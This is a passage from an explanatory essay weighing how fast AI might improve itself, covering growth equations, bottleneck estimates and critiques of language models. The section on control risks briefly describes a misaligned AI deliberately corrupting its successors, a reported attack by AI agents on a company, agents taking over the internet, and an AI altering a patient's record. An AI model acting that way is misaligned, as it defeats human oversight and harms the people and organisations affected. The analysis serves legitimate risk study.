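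10^13 / (5 × 10^5) = 2 × 10^7

That is the equivalent of 20 million researchers, while the leading companies employ thousands. If the estimate of the tokens needed for a day's work is off by a factor of ten in either direction, the figure could be anywhere from 2 million to 200 million. The calculation also assumes that an expert-level AI researcher would cost no more to run than today's models, and it does not address whether 20 million researchers could all find useful work.

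Companies would have a strong incentive to use this workforce on their own research. In ten of the interviews by Field and colleagues, researchers pointed out that chips serving customers can't be used for research at the same time. One suggested that $100,000 worth of computing might do research that would cost $1 million in salaries. If so, a company would lose money by selling that computing for less than the research was worth.

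Better AI therefore means more and better research labour. If researchers halve the computing a model needs, the company can run twice as many copies on the same chips. If they make the model more capable, every copy becomes a better researcher. Human scientists do not multiply in this way when they make a discovery. The price of a given level of AI performance has fallen by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, depending on the task, and Chan and colleagues attribute a substantial part of the fall to better software. Once AI did all the research, even today's pace of efficiency gains would enlarge the workforce a hundredfold within months or years, whereas the number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

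Earlier technologies had feedback loops too. Engineers use computers to design better chips, for example, but manufacturing those chips usually takes years. An AI company can put an improved model to work on research almost immediately, using chips it already owns. The strongest arguments for a fast take-off therefore concern software and do not require better chips.

To show that a larger workforce would matter, Chan and colleagues ask what would happen if there were a tenth as many researchers today, or if they worked at a tenth of the speed. Progress would probably slow dramatically. It is therefore plausible that adding researchers would speed progress up, but we can't infer by how much. Losing nine of its ten cooks would greatly reduce the number of meals a restaurant serves, but hiring ninety more would not multiply it by ten. The size of the speed-up depends on how much extra labour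 contributes and how quickly the easy discoveries run out.

### The growth equation

The philosopher Toby Ord reviews attempts to put this argument into mathematics. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, describes a simple model that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. Suppose AI does all the work of making computers faster, and the first doubling of speed takes two years. The AI then runs twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The total never exceeds four years:

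2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4

In Solomonoff's model, every doubling requires the same amount of thought. In practice, researchers make the easy discoveries first, and later ones demand more work. The economist Charles Jones allowed for this in 1995 with an equation for technological progress, which several recent models apply to AI:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

Here A is the efficiency of AI, meaning how much work it does with a given amount of computing, and dA/dt is how fast A rises. L is the amount of research labour, and δ (delta) is the productivity of each researcher.

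The exponent λ (lambda) describes how much extra researchers speed up progress. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number makes progress only about 1.5 times as fast, because some researchers duplicate each other's work or have trouble coordinating.

The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. Its effect is easier to see after dividing both sides of the equation by A, which gives the percentage growth rate:

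growth rate = δ L^λ A^(−β)

With a fixed number of researchers and a β of 0.6, the growth rate falls by about a third every time A doubles. Jones explained that technology had progressed steadily because a growing population had supplied ever more researchers.

AI could supply them much faster. Once AI does all the research, the amount of labour is the amount of computing, C, multiplied by the efficiency with which AI uses it, so L = C × A. Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought and several co-authors model this case, and Ord sets out the substitution:

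dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

If C stays fixed, doubling A now doubles the number of AI researchers, which multiplies A's percentage growth rate by 2^λ, but it also makes the remaining ideas harder to find, which divides that rate by 2^β. The rate therefore rises when λ is greater than β, stays constant when they are equal, and falls when λ is smaller.

A worked example shows how much depends on the difference. Suppose λ is 0.6 and A is growing at 100 per cent a year when AI takes over all the research. Because the gains compound continuously, A would double in about eight months at that rate. If β is 0.4, the exponent on A is 1.2, and the number of years until A has risen a thousandfold is:

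(1 − 1000^(−0.2)) / 0.2 = 3.7

If β is 0.6, the exponent is exactly 1 and the answer is the natural logarithm of 1,000, or 6.9 years. If β is 0.8, the exponent is 0.8 and the answer is 14.9 years.

| β | First tenfold gain | Second tenfold gain | Third tenfold gain | Total for a thousandfold gain | Growth rate at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.8 years | 1.2 years | 0.7 years | 3.7 years | 398% a year |
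| 0.6 | 2.3 years | 2.3 years | 2.3 years | 6.9 years | 100% a year |
| 0.8 | 2.9 years | 4.6 years | 7.3 years | 14.9 years | 25% a year |

(The last row does not add up exactly because of rounding.) Only the first case is an intelligence explosion, and it is the only one quick enough to count as a fast take-off. The times also depend on the starting rate, and each would double if A began by growing at 50 per cent a year.

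It would be hard to tell early on which case applied. After one year, A would have risen 3.1-fold if β were 0.4, 2.7-fold if it were 0.6 and 2.5-fold if it were 0.8. A measurement error of 20 per cent could easily lead someone to mistake one case for another, even though the time needed for a thousandfold gain differs by a factor of four. Ord argues more generally that, outside the simplest models, nobody can tell from returns over a limited period whether growth will become explosive.

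If λ exceeds β, the equation also implies that A becomes infinite in a finite time, which is impossible. With a β of 0.4, this takes exactly five years. Ord is not sure that anyone in the field expects this to happen. Supporters of such models claim only that the equation could be a good description of part of the rise, before some limit takes over. Ord thinks a likely limit is the minimum time that each round of improvement takes.

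### What the numbers might be

Chan and colleagues divide the exponent λ by the exponent β to get r. Progress accelerates when r is above 1. In the worked example, r is 1.5 in the fast case, 1 in the steady case and 0.75 in the slow one.

The main estimates come from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who used historical data on progress in three subfields of AI. Chan and colleagues report that Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of r lie between 1.2 and 1.9. Across the subfields, λ averages 1.40 and β averages 1.01, a difference of 0.39. Each doubling of A then multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so the next doubling takes 76 per cent as long as the one before.

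Chan and colleagues start with a doubling time of 4.5 months, the recent rate at which better software has reduced the computing needed to train a model of given ability. Nine doublings would then take about 17 months:

4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17

By then, progress would be more than ten times as fast as at the start, so a year's progress at today's pace would take about five weeks, and A would have risen 512-fold. A tenth doubling would take less than two more weeks and bring the gain to roughly a thousandfold. This is much faster than even the fast case in the worked example, partly because the starting rate is higher and partly because λ exceeds β by more. The last stages are also hard to believe, since training a leading model can now take three months or more.

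The central estimates of r favour acceleration, but they are very uncertain. The 90 per cent credible intervals for the three subfields, which should each contain the true value with 90 per cent probability, are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21. Two of them include values below 1, at which progress would slow down even after AI had taken over all the research.

The average λ of 1.40 is a further reason for caution. In Ord's account of the equation, λ represents the loss from duplicated work, so it is at most 1. A λ of 1.40 would mean that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. Researchers sometimes achieve more together than separately, but the number of chips also grew rapidly in the same years, and Chan and colleagues warn that some of the gains attributed to researchers may have come from computing. That would make r too high for a future in which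 computing grows slowly. If λ were 1 and β stayed at 1.01, growth would hardly accelerate or slow. Both estimates come from the same data, so we can't properly change one and keep the other, but the example shows how much the result depends on an unusually high λ.

Other errors could make estimates of r too high or too low. Ho and Whitfill measured research labour by counting the people who had published papers in each subfield. This omits researchers in neighbouring fields who contributed to the progress, but a wider definition would include people who did not. Most estimates also leave out improvements that companies make after a model's main training, such as better ways of using software tools, and including these could raise r. Even a perfect estimate might not apply to the future, because economists have tested such equations on technologies that grew by a few per cent a year, with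 far fewer researchers than 20 million.

In the AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) prefer to start their forecast from "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. An uplift of 1 means no help, so they subtract 1 and estimate how quickly the remainder doubles. If AI made engineers 1.5 times as fast, for instance, the remainder would be 0.5, and three doublings would raise it to 4, or an uplift of 5. They extend the trend until it reaches the uplift they expect from an automated coder. The group previously relied on time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. They concede that it is unclear which time horizon would correspond to an automated coder, or whether any finite one would.

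The group's changes of mind show how uncertain such modelling is. The AI Futures Project's model of December 2025 put full automation of coding about three to five years later than its previous model, partly because the group had become less optimistic about how much AI would speed up research before that point. In November 2026 Lifland and colleagues moved their forecast earlier after METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimated that the pace of progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled. They now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They published quickly and acknowledged that the modelling might contain errors, but thought these very unlikely to undermine the main conclusions.

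### Data and tasks that resist automation

The growth equation leaves out some things AI research needs besides labour. Experiments need computing power and training takes time, so a huge workforce could end up waiting for computers to become available and for training runs to finish. Chan and colleagues consider the evidence on the computing limit mixed, and they have no direct evidence on how much long training runs would slow progress.

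Data could also run short. Companies have trained their models largely on internet text, and the supply of that text is on track to grow too slowly to sustain even the current rate of progress after 2028. Human experts may also struggle to produce useful examples for AI that is better than they are. Progress in mathematics and programming has recently depended less on material from people, because a model can attempt a problem, have a computer check the answer and learn from the result. This method suits AI research fairly well, since an agent can change a training program, run it and measure whether the model improved. It suits biology less, because checking an idea may require a slow and expensive experiment.

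Some parts of AI research may prove much harder to automate than others. If AI did 99 per cent of the work instantly but people still had to do the last 1 per cent at their usual speed, research would be at most a hundred times as fast, however many AI researchers there were. The limit rises as AI takes over more of what remains. Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek modelled this problem in July 2026, including the automation of both software and chip research. They found that fast enough automation in both could in principle produce an explosion despite such bottlenecks, as Chan and colleagues report. This is a result from a mathematical model, and nobody yet has good data on which tasks will be hard to automate or how much they would slow the rest.

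Chan and colleagues conclude that a coherent route to an intelligence explosion fits the available evidence, but they do not think one has begun. Productivity gains from AI have so far been too small for progress to accelerate without more researchers or more chips, though newer systems are probably getting close to that threshold.

### Efficiency and intelligence

The main objection to the growth equation is that A measures efficiency, not intelligence. If A rose a thousandfold, a company could run a thousand times as many AI researchers on the same chips, or perhaps the same number at a much higher speed. "A thousand times" has a clear meaning here, unlike in Wang's phrase, but the researchers need not be any smarter than before. Ord accepts the objection. He says the model describes an "efficiency explosion", or more precisely a "labour explosion", and that modelling an actual intelligence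 explosion remains an important gap.

He replies that the model may still be useful as a lower bound. AI researchers could work on making AI more intelligent as well as cheaper to run, and the best strategy would presumably include both. If efficiency gains alone would produce explosive progress, being able to pursue intelligence too shouldn't slow it down. Chan and colleagues add that even a very large number of mediocre researchers may be unable to replace one genius. If so, greater ability would add more to research than the equation allows, because the equation counts ability only as extra workers.

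This is a good reply about research labour if the equation is right about efficiency. If λ is smaller than β, or if the AI researchers spend most of their time waiting for chips, the lower bound is low. The extra labour also might not produce a more intelligent system. A thousand times as many researchers would make success more likely, but the equation doesn't account for how difficult the problem is.

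Ord himself cautions that even unlimited computing might not allow today's kinds of AI to succeed in fields where there is no clear way to rate the quality of an answer, because much of the recent progress has come from training on tasks with answers that a computer can check. Many fields of medicine are like this because treatment plans take so long to judge. An explosion in efficiency could therefore produce superhuman programmers and mathematicians well before a superhuman doctor, and AI with such gaps would not yet be superintelligent. Chan and colleagues also think AI could become superhuman in narrow fields long before it does so in general, which would give society more time to respond.

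### Why speed matters for control

A fast take-off would leave less time to notice and correct mistakes. Ord points out that if each new model were far more capable than the last, people would lose the chance to learn from the harm done by moderately powerful systems. A hospital network, for example, might discover a dangerous fault in an AI agent only after several much more capable generations had replaced it. Ord also warns that a single misaligned system doing AI research could deliberately corrupt all its successors. Preventing that would be harder if, as Chan and colleagues fear, people who handed such work to AI gradually lost the expertise to check it.

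Defences would also speed up, though not equally in all fields. Chan and colleagues expect that AI might find and repair software weaknesses about as fast as it helped attackers exploit them. The balance could be worse in medicine. AI could help design both a virus and a vaccine, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture, distribute and administer a vaccine.

These concerns have led the head of Anthropic to call for slower progress. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote in September that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because it was getting better at building the next generation of AI. He said that recursive self-improvement was starting to happen across the industry, including at Anthropic. This alarmed him, as did the July attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face. He feared that a similar group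 of agents that was more capable but no better aligned could take over the entire internet within six to twelve months.

Amodei is well placed to see how his own company's research is changing, but he also has an interest in people believing that its models are powerful. His account is therefore useful evidence about the direction of change but weak evidence about where it will end. An early speed-up is consistent with all three cases in the worked example, including the one in which growth gradually fades.

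Amodei proposed that AI companies give independent evaluators the kind of access employees have, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of unchecked progress, and that governments seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first of these without waiting for others. Amodei thought even an extra year or two before AI reached critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time to make the systems safer. Such a delay would help most in a fast take-off, where two years would add more than half to the 3.7 years that a thousandfold gain takes, compared with less than a seventh to the 14.9 years in the slow case.

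In November, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), proposing legislation that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He still considered a complete halt to AI development neither feasible nor desirable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic will now wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve future AI, and that the delay could grow over time. A two-week wait would make little difference if each round of improvement took three months, but it would halve the pace if rounds shrank to two weeks.

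## The case that progress would be slower or stop short

Many people who think superintelligence is possible still doubt that it would come in a sudden leap. They accept that AI can help to build better AI. But each round of improvement takes time, and it uses things that thinking cannot supply, such as computing power and laboratory tests. (Whether current methods can reach superintelligence at all is a separate dispute.)

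### The length of each round

In the growth equation behind the case for a fast take-off, AI improves continuously and each gain is put to use at once. Real progress comes in rounds, because someone has to find a better method, train a model with it and set that model to work before it can help with the next round. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time, and compares the process to the howl of a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel between them, so the volume rises in steps of that length. Listeners rarely notice such short steps, but in AI the steps can last months or years.

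In the continuous equation, growth that is faster than exponential always leads to a vertical asymptote, a date at which A, the measure of AI's ability or efficiency, becomes infinite. This cannot happen if AI improves in rounds that all take the same time, because only a finite number of rounds fit in before any given date, and each adds a finite amount to A.

Ord's theorem gives the exact condition. Let Tₙ be the length of the nth round and ΔAₙ the amount by which that round raises A. Growth has a vertical asymptote if, and only if, both of these statements are true:

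T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … adds up to a finite time

ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … grows beyond every limit

Infinitely many rounds must fit into a finite time, and their gains must not level off. Rounds can keep getting shorter and still take unlimited time in total. If they last a year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter of a year and so on, the total eventually passes any number of years, though it takes more than 12,000 rounds to pass ten years. If each round instead takes half as long as the one before, the total never exceeds twice the length of the first.

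Larger gains cannot make up for rounds that shorten too slowly. Growth can therefore be faster than exponential without having an asymptote, and Ord concludes that this is the default once a model includes rounds. He gives the example of a measure that rises by 10 per cent one month, 20 per cent the next and 30 per cent the month after. If the pattern continues, the growth rate keeps climbing but the measure never becomes infinite.

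This result rules out less than it seems to, as we can see by putting numbers on two processes that Ord describes. In the first, the rounds last 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 of a year, and so on, and each multiplies A by 2^A. A rises from 1 to 2, then 8, then 2,048 in under two years, and after the next round it has more than 600 digits. This process has no asymptote. In the second, the nth round lasts 1/n^1.01 years and adds only 1/n to A. This process has an asymptote about 100 years away, but after ten years A has risen from 1 to less than 12. For anyone concerned with the next decade, how short the rounds can become matters much more than whether the curve has an asymptote.

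### Solomonoff's model with a minimum round

Solomonoff's model shows what a lower limit on the generation time would do. The first doubling of computer speed takes two years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, so ten doublings take just under four years:

2 + 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/256 = 3.996

By then a doubling would take less than a day and a half, and the twentieth would take about two minutes. In those two minutes, the AI would have to design, manufacture and install computers that ran twice as fast as its current ones.

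Suppose instead that no round can take less than three months. The first four doublings are unaffected, and the other six take three months each:

2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + (6 × 1/4) = 5.25

| Doublings | Increase in speed | Time with no minimum | Time with a three-month minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16-fold | 3.75 years | 3.75 years |
| 10 | about a thousandfold | just under 4 years | 5.25 years |
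| 20 | about a millionfold | just under 4 years | 7.75 years |
| 30 | about a billionfold | just under 4 years | 10.25 years |

From the fourth doubling onwards, growth is no faster than exponential, but it is still 16-fold a year, and the minimum doubling time delays the thousandfold gain by only 15 months. The delay becomes long only for much larger gains.

Growth is exponential here because every round doubles the speed. If each round instead added a fixed amount, progress would become linear once the rounds reached their minimum length. Ord finds it plausible that each round adds a constant proportion. In his account of how an explosion might then unfold, progress starts at the exponential rate that human researchers can sustain, and its growth rate climbs as automation shortens the rounds. Progress then settles at a much faster exponential rate and finally levels off.

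Ord thinks it very unlikely that the time between generations of AI can fall arbitrarily close to zero. An AI can rewrite its scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools, in seconds. But designing a better version of pretraining, the main stage of a model's training, takes months, and a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, which prints the finest patterns on today's chips, could take decades. Quick improvements such as scaffold rewrites affect only a small part of what makes AI good at research, so they would probably soon run out if nothing else changed.

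### Training runs and chips

A leading model took about three months to train in early 2025. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates how much retraining would delay an intelligence explosion. Its rough central guess is that, without retraining, software would have to double in efficiency five times before the pace of progress doubled. Retraining raises this to six, because the company has to use one doubling to halve the training time instead of making a more capable model. Acceleration then takes about 20 per cent longer. Ho and Whitfill's average figures imply faster acceleration, with the pace doubling after only about 2.6 doublings of efficiency. One more doubling would lengthen that process by almost 40 per cent, so retraining causes a proportionally larger delay in the faster forecasts.

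That calculation assumes training runs have already become shorter by the time AI takes over all the research. If automation comes suddenly, the delay is longer. In one of Forethought's simple simulations, efficiency goes to infinity in about 5 months without retraining, in 10 months if the first training run lasts 30 days, and in 16 months if it lasts 100 days. Forethought therefore thinks an explosion in less than 10 months is unlikely, unless training times fall beforehand or companies can improve AI greatly without retraining it, for example by giving it better tools.

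All these results depend on companies continuing to shorten their training runs, which Ord doubts they can do indefinitely. He suggests that governments could require the leading companies to report their generation times. A rule could also set a minimum generation time. Anthropic's new 14-day wait works this way, but the minimum is low, since it would still allow 26 doublings a year in Solomonoff's model.

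Making chips would cause longer delays. *Three types of intelligence explosion*, by Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, separates the software loop, in which AI designs better AI, from the loops that involve making better chips and more of them. The chip loops need factories and specialised machines, which AI cannot build just by thinking faster. Solomonoff's model concerns the speed of computers, so it describes a chip loop, where rounds of a day or two are hardest to believe. If software progress stalled for lack of computing power, further progress would have to wait for the chip factories.

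### Can research labour replace computing power?

Even a huge workforce of AI researchers could end up waiting for chips on which to run its experiments. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) sets out this objection in detail before arguing against it, using a formula with which economists describe production:

Y = [½K^ρ + ½L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is the pace of software progress, K is the computing power available for experiments, and L is research labour. All three equal 1 today. The number ρ (rho) describes how easily labour and computing power can replace each other. If ρ is negative and K stays at 1, even unlimited labour cannot raise Y above 2^(−1/ρ).

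| ρ | Highest possible pace, compared with today |
|---|---|
| −1 | 2 times |
| −0.4 | about 6 times |
| −0.2 | 32 times |
| −0.1 | 1,024 times |
| 0 or above | no ceiling |

In its objection, Epoch AI cited an estimate from American manufacturing that corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4. If that applied to AI research, even an unlimited number of superintelligent researchers could make progress only about six times as fast as today. Progress would then slow as new ideas became harder to find.

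Forethought replies that factories are a poor guide to research. In the studies behind such estimates, the ratio of labour to capital typically varied by a factor of about two, whereas an intelligence explosion would change it by many powers of ten. The studies also count extra workers without accounting for how clever they are. Eight AI researchers in a separate survey gave a median guess that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one. With almost unlimited labour, a company could also design better experiments, make them smaller and stop unpromising ones early. Forethought thinks ρ most likely lies between −0.2 and 0, which would put the ceiling at no less than 32 times today's pace. It bases this range on argument and conversations with AI researchers, since nobody has measured ρ well for AI research.

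Parker Whitfill, one of the two researchers behind the main estimates of r, has tried with Cheryl Wu to measure how easily computing power and people can replace each other. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) studies OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, when computing power became much cheaper relative to salaries. If the companies responded by shifting strongly from people to chips, that would suggest the two are easy to substitute. The paper expresses the result as an elasticity of substitution. There is a ceiling if the value is below 1 and none if it is above 1.

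Whitfill and Wu's estimate was 2.58 when they measured computing power directly. But leading models grew so much between 2014 and 2024 that an experiment at close to full scale came to need far more computing power. When they instead counted how many such experiments a company could run, the estimate was −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments. An intelligence explosion would then require ideas to become easier to find as AI improved, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

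The study had only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing. They took the ratio from a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research computing as on training in 2024, and applied it to every company and year. This in effect assumes that the number of near-full-scale experiments never changed, and Whitfill and Wu warn that their second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. The data therefore can't settle the dispute, but the two estimates do show what it depends on.

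The main question is whether useful experiments have to grow along with the leading models. If researchers can learn enough from small experiments, better software reduces the computing power each one needs, and the number of possible experiments grows along with the number of AI researchers. Forethought points out that the world has enough computing power for fewer near-full-scale experiments than it did ten years ago, because training runs have grown faster than the total supply of AI chips, yet software progress has not slowed. This is good evidence against the strict view that only near-full-scale experiments count. It doesn't rule out a milder bottleneck, because the number of researchers was also rising quickly and could have hidden the effect.

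A milder bottleneck could still prevent an explosion. Suppose ρ is 0, so that there is no ceiling, but extra labour brings diminishing returns while computing power stays fixed. Progress then accelerates only if r multiplied by labour's weight in producing research is above 1. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* gives labour a weight of about one third and computing power about two thirds. Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 would then fall to between 0.4 and 0.6, and progress would slow down. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives labour a weight of 0.7 when modelling technological research in general, because wages make up about 70 per cent of spending on research and development. With that weight, the range would be 0.84 to 1.33, which spans the threshold. No correction would be necessary if better software reduced the computing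 power needed for experiments as fast as it multiplied AI researchers.

Some models of AI progress don't include a shortage of computing power for experiments. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses one such model, though it acknowledges that a shortage could hold back progress. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* proposes ways to test this more directly, including giving research teams randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing their progress.

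A shortage of data could also slow progress. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* argues that the lack of human experts who could teach a superhuman AI would slow an explosion but not stop it, because models can already exceed human performance through trial and error.

### Tests in the physical world

Trial and error is very fast when it happens inside a computer. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* gives the example of AlphaZero, a chess program that mastered the game in four hours of training. Medical research has no equivalent, because chemists need days or weeks to make a new molecule, toxicity tests take weeks or months, and clinical trials take years. Even a correct theory may take decades to confirm. Physicists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964 and detected it in 2012.

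Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, argues from such examples that a superintelligence could not quickly invent radically new physical technology. Luuk, who works at the drug company Pfizer and the University of Tartu, tested the argument with a computer simulation. In it, an agent faces 100 real hypotheses, some of which it can test only after confirming others. Five of the six scenarios also include many worthless hypotheses, which can never lead to progress. Each test takes a fixed time and gives a yes or a no.

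Intelligence in the simulation is the probability, q, that the agent picks the best hypothesis available. Otherwise it picks one at random. If a fraction p of the hypotheses would lead to progress, the chance that the next test succeeds is:

q + (1 − q)p

Luuk gives a superintelligent agent a q of 0.9 and a regular agent a q of 0.1. If half the hypotheses are productive, the agents' chances of success are 0.95 and 0.55, so the superintelligent agent is only about 1.7 times as fast. If one in twenty is productive, the chances are 0.905 and 0.145, and it is about six times as fast. As the share of productive hypotheses approaches zero, its advantage approaches a factor of 9 (0.9 / 0.1).

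The simulation ran each scenario 100 times. The table gives the average time each agent needed to make all the progress it could. One unit is the time a test takes in a digital setting, and a physical test takes 100 units.

| Scenario | Regular agent | Superintelligent agent | Speed advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% already known, no worthless hypotheses | 22.0 | 12.2 | 1.8 times |
| 70% already known, three worthless hypotheses for each real one | 97.8 | 13.1 | 7.5 times |
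| Digital, 10% known, nine worthless for each real one | 90.3 | 10.5 | 8.6 times |
| The same, with approval delays | 146 | 51.5 | 2.8 times |
| Physical, 10% known, nine worthless for each real one | 8,753 | 979 | 8.9 times |
| The same, with approval delays | 10,093 | 1,846 | 5.5 times |

The 1.8-fold advantage comes from the easiest scenario, in which most of the knowledge already exists and even random guesses often succeed, so quoting it as the general value of superior intelligence would be misleading. The absolute times support Luuk's argument better. In the physical scenario without delays, the superintelligent agent is almost nine times as fast as the regular one, but it still needs about 93 times as long as in the digital scenario. Approval delays, such as requiring a second person to sign off on an important step, slow the superintelligent agent almost fivefold in the digital setting,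 but the regular agent only 1.6-fold. The superintelligent agent wastes little time on bad hypotheses, so the delays make up more of its total time.

The maximum advantage of nine follows from Luuk's choice of 0.9 and 0.1, and he offers no measurement showing that 0.1 describes human scientists. If he had chosen 0.5 instead of 0.1, the advantage could not have exceeded 1.8 in a pool with the same mix of hypotheses. The superintelligent agent was 55 times as fast in the physical scenario without delays when he compared it with an agent whose q was 0.009.

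A more serious problem with the simulation is that all the agents end up making about the same number of discoveries, between 9 and 12 on average, and about the same progress. More intelligent agents only get there sooner, so the simulation leaves out any discovery that people could not have made themselves.

The agents also test one hypothesis at a time, whereas a drug company can screen thousands of compounds at once. Luuk replies that parallel tests produce more results but often don't shorten the wait for a result that the next step depends on. This is convincing for clinical trials, where doctors may have to follow patients for years however many trials are running. His assumption in the simulation that the length of a test never changes is weaker, because he concedes that better instruments could make later tests much faster.

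Simple models give very different answers about how far thinking can replace tests, which is the same question as how far labour can replace chips. If a project spends half its time waiting for a laboratory, faster thinking can at most double its speed. But the formula in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* assumes that more thinking can always make up for some missing equipment, so a thousand times as much thinking raises research effort about 126-fold (1,000^0.7) with no extra laboratories. The answer presumably varies by field.

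Luuk accepts that knowledge can grow quickly where tests run at computer speed. Much AI research works this way, so his argument does little to show that AI could not improve itself quickly. It is better evidence about what a superintelligence could do once it existed. A superintelligence would still need trials to develop a new drug, but if it had access to a patient's digital record, it could alter the record without any experiment.

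### Ceilings, and how fast a slower course could be

An intelligence explosion could also stop because little was left to improve. Ord lists several possible limits. Even a perfect reasoner would need experiments and could not predict chaotic events far ahead. The best possible silicon chip or neural network may fall well short of what some other technology could achieve. Training data also lacks much of what people know but never write down. The explosion could stall before reaching any of these limits if the AI that began it had a weakness it could not overcome.

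A standard equation for growth towards a ceiling is:

dA/dt = kA(1 − A/M)

Here M is the ceiling and k is the growth rate when A is far below it. The growth rate is 99 per cent of k when A is 1 per cent of M, 50 per cent when A is half of M, and 10 per cent when A is 90 per cent of M. Early measurements would therefore give almost no warning of a ceiling, and nobody knows whether the ceiling is just above human ability or far beyond it.

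A test with no maximum score would not reveal a limit on a model's abilities either. A model's time horizon could in theory become infinite, but Ord notes that this would mean only that the model never failed at the kinds of task in the test. It could still lack creativity, for example, or the ability to learn from a few cases.

As Ord himself says, these arguments don't show that a slower course would be safe. Suppose human researchers working alone would raise AI's ability along some curve A(t), and AI made all their work ten times as fast. Ability would then follow A(10t). This curve has the same shape and need not include an explosion, but each year would bring a decade of progress. A health regulator that took a year to assess an AI agent would approve a system already ten years out of date by today's standards.

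Not all supporters of the software explosion expect the extreme version. Forethought very tentatively gives a 10 to 40 per cent chance that software alone will multiply effective training compute (the computing used in training, adjusted for better software) at least 100,000-fold in under a year. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden think a software explosion will probably (about 60 per cent) compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, but give only about a 20 per cent chance that it will compress more than ten. The sixfold ceiling implied by Epoch AI's manufacturing figure would apply only to software progress. It would not rule out three years of progress in one, at least until ideas became much harder to find.

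## The case that superintelligence is not close

Most arguments for a slower course accept that AI could reach superintelligence and dispute only the speed. Other critics think superintelligence is distant because they believe today's methods lack something essential that more computing will not supply. Still others think the idea is confused because it treats intelligence as one thing that a machine could have far more of than a person. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to become very useful but think institutions will take decades to absorb it.

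### What today's models may lack

LeCun criticises large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude, which learn mainly by predicting the next token of a text. In January 2026 he told the Financial Times that they were a dead end for superintelligence, according to Storyboard18's *Godfather of AI Yann LeCun tells tech industry everything it knows about* (2026). A Chinese technology site reported his latest statement on 30 November, in IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026). He said that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI, and supported this with a calculation. Nearly all the public text on the internet comes to 20 or 30 trillion tokens, at about three bytes each:

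30 trillion × 3 bytes = 90 terabytes

A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry about two megabytes a second:

16,000 × 3,600 × 2 megabytes ≈ 115 terabytes

LeCun rounds both results to 100 terabytes, so by his calculation a small child takes in about as much data through the eyes as people have published online in writing. The calculation therefore doesn't show that models get too little data. His argument depends on his view that text captures only a narrow, abstract part of human knowledge, so a model that learns from it has no sound intuition for physics, causes or space.

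Bytes are a crude measure of how much we learn from sight, because most of what we see repeats what we saw a moment before. Children born blind also grow up to be as intelligent as others. LeCun could reply that they learn about the physical world through touch, movement and hearing, so their example shows only that vision isn't essential. A bigger problem is that his claim is about training on text alone, and models already learn from images and by trial and error too. He could therefore be right about text, and superintelligence could still arrive soon.

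LeCun proposes building "world models", systems that learn how the physical world behaves and can predict the results of their actions. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), which LeCun co-wrote, explains that such a system would predict a compact description of a scene instead of every pixel. It could then test a plan internally before acting. LeCun left Meta in November 2025 to found AMI, a company for building world models, which has raised $1.03 billion. He has given no definite date for its first model, according to The News International's *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence*. He grants that language models are becoming very good at writing code, but says they have no lasting memory of past interactions. He now has a commercial interest in language models falling short,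 just as the companies that sell them have an interest in their success.

Goldfeder and colleagues also repeat an older argument of LeCun's, that a language model's errors multiply as its output gets longer. If each token has a chance *e* of going wrong, the chance that *n* tokens are all correct is:

P = (1 − e)^n

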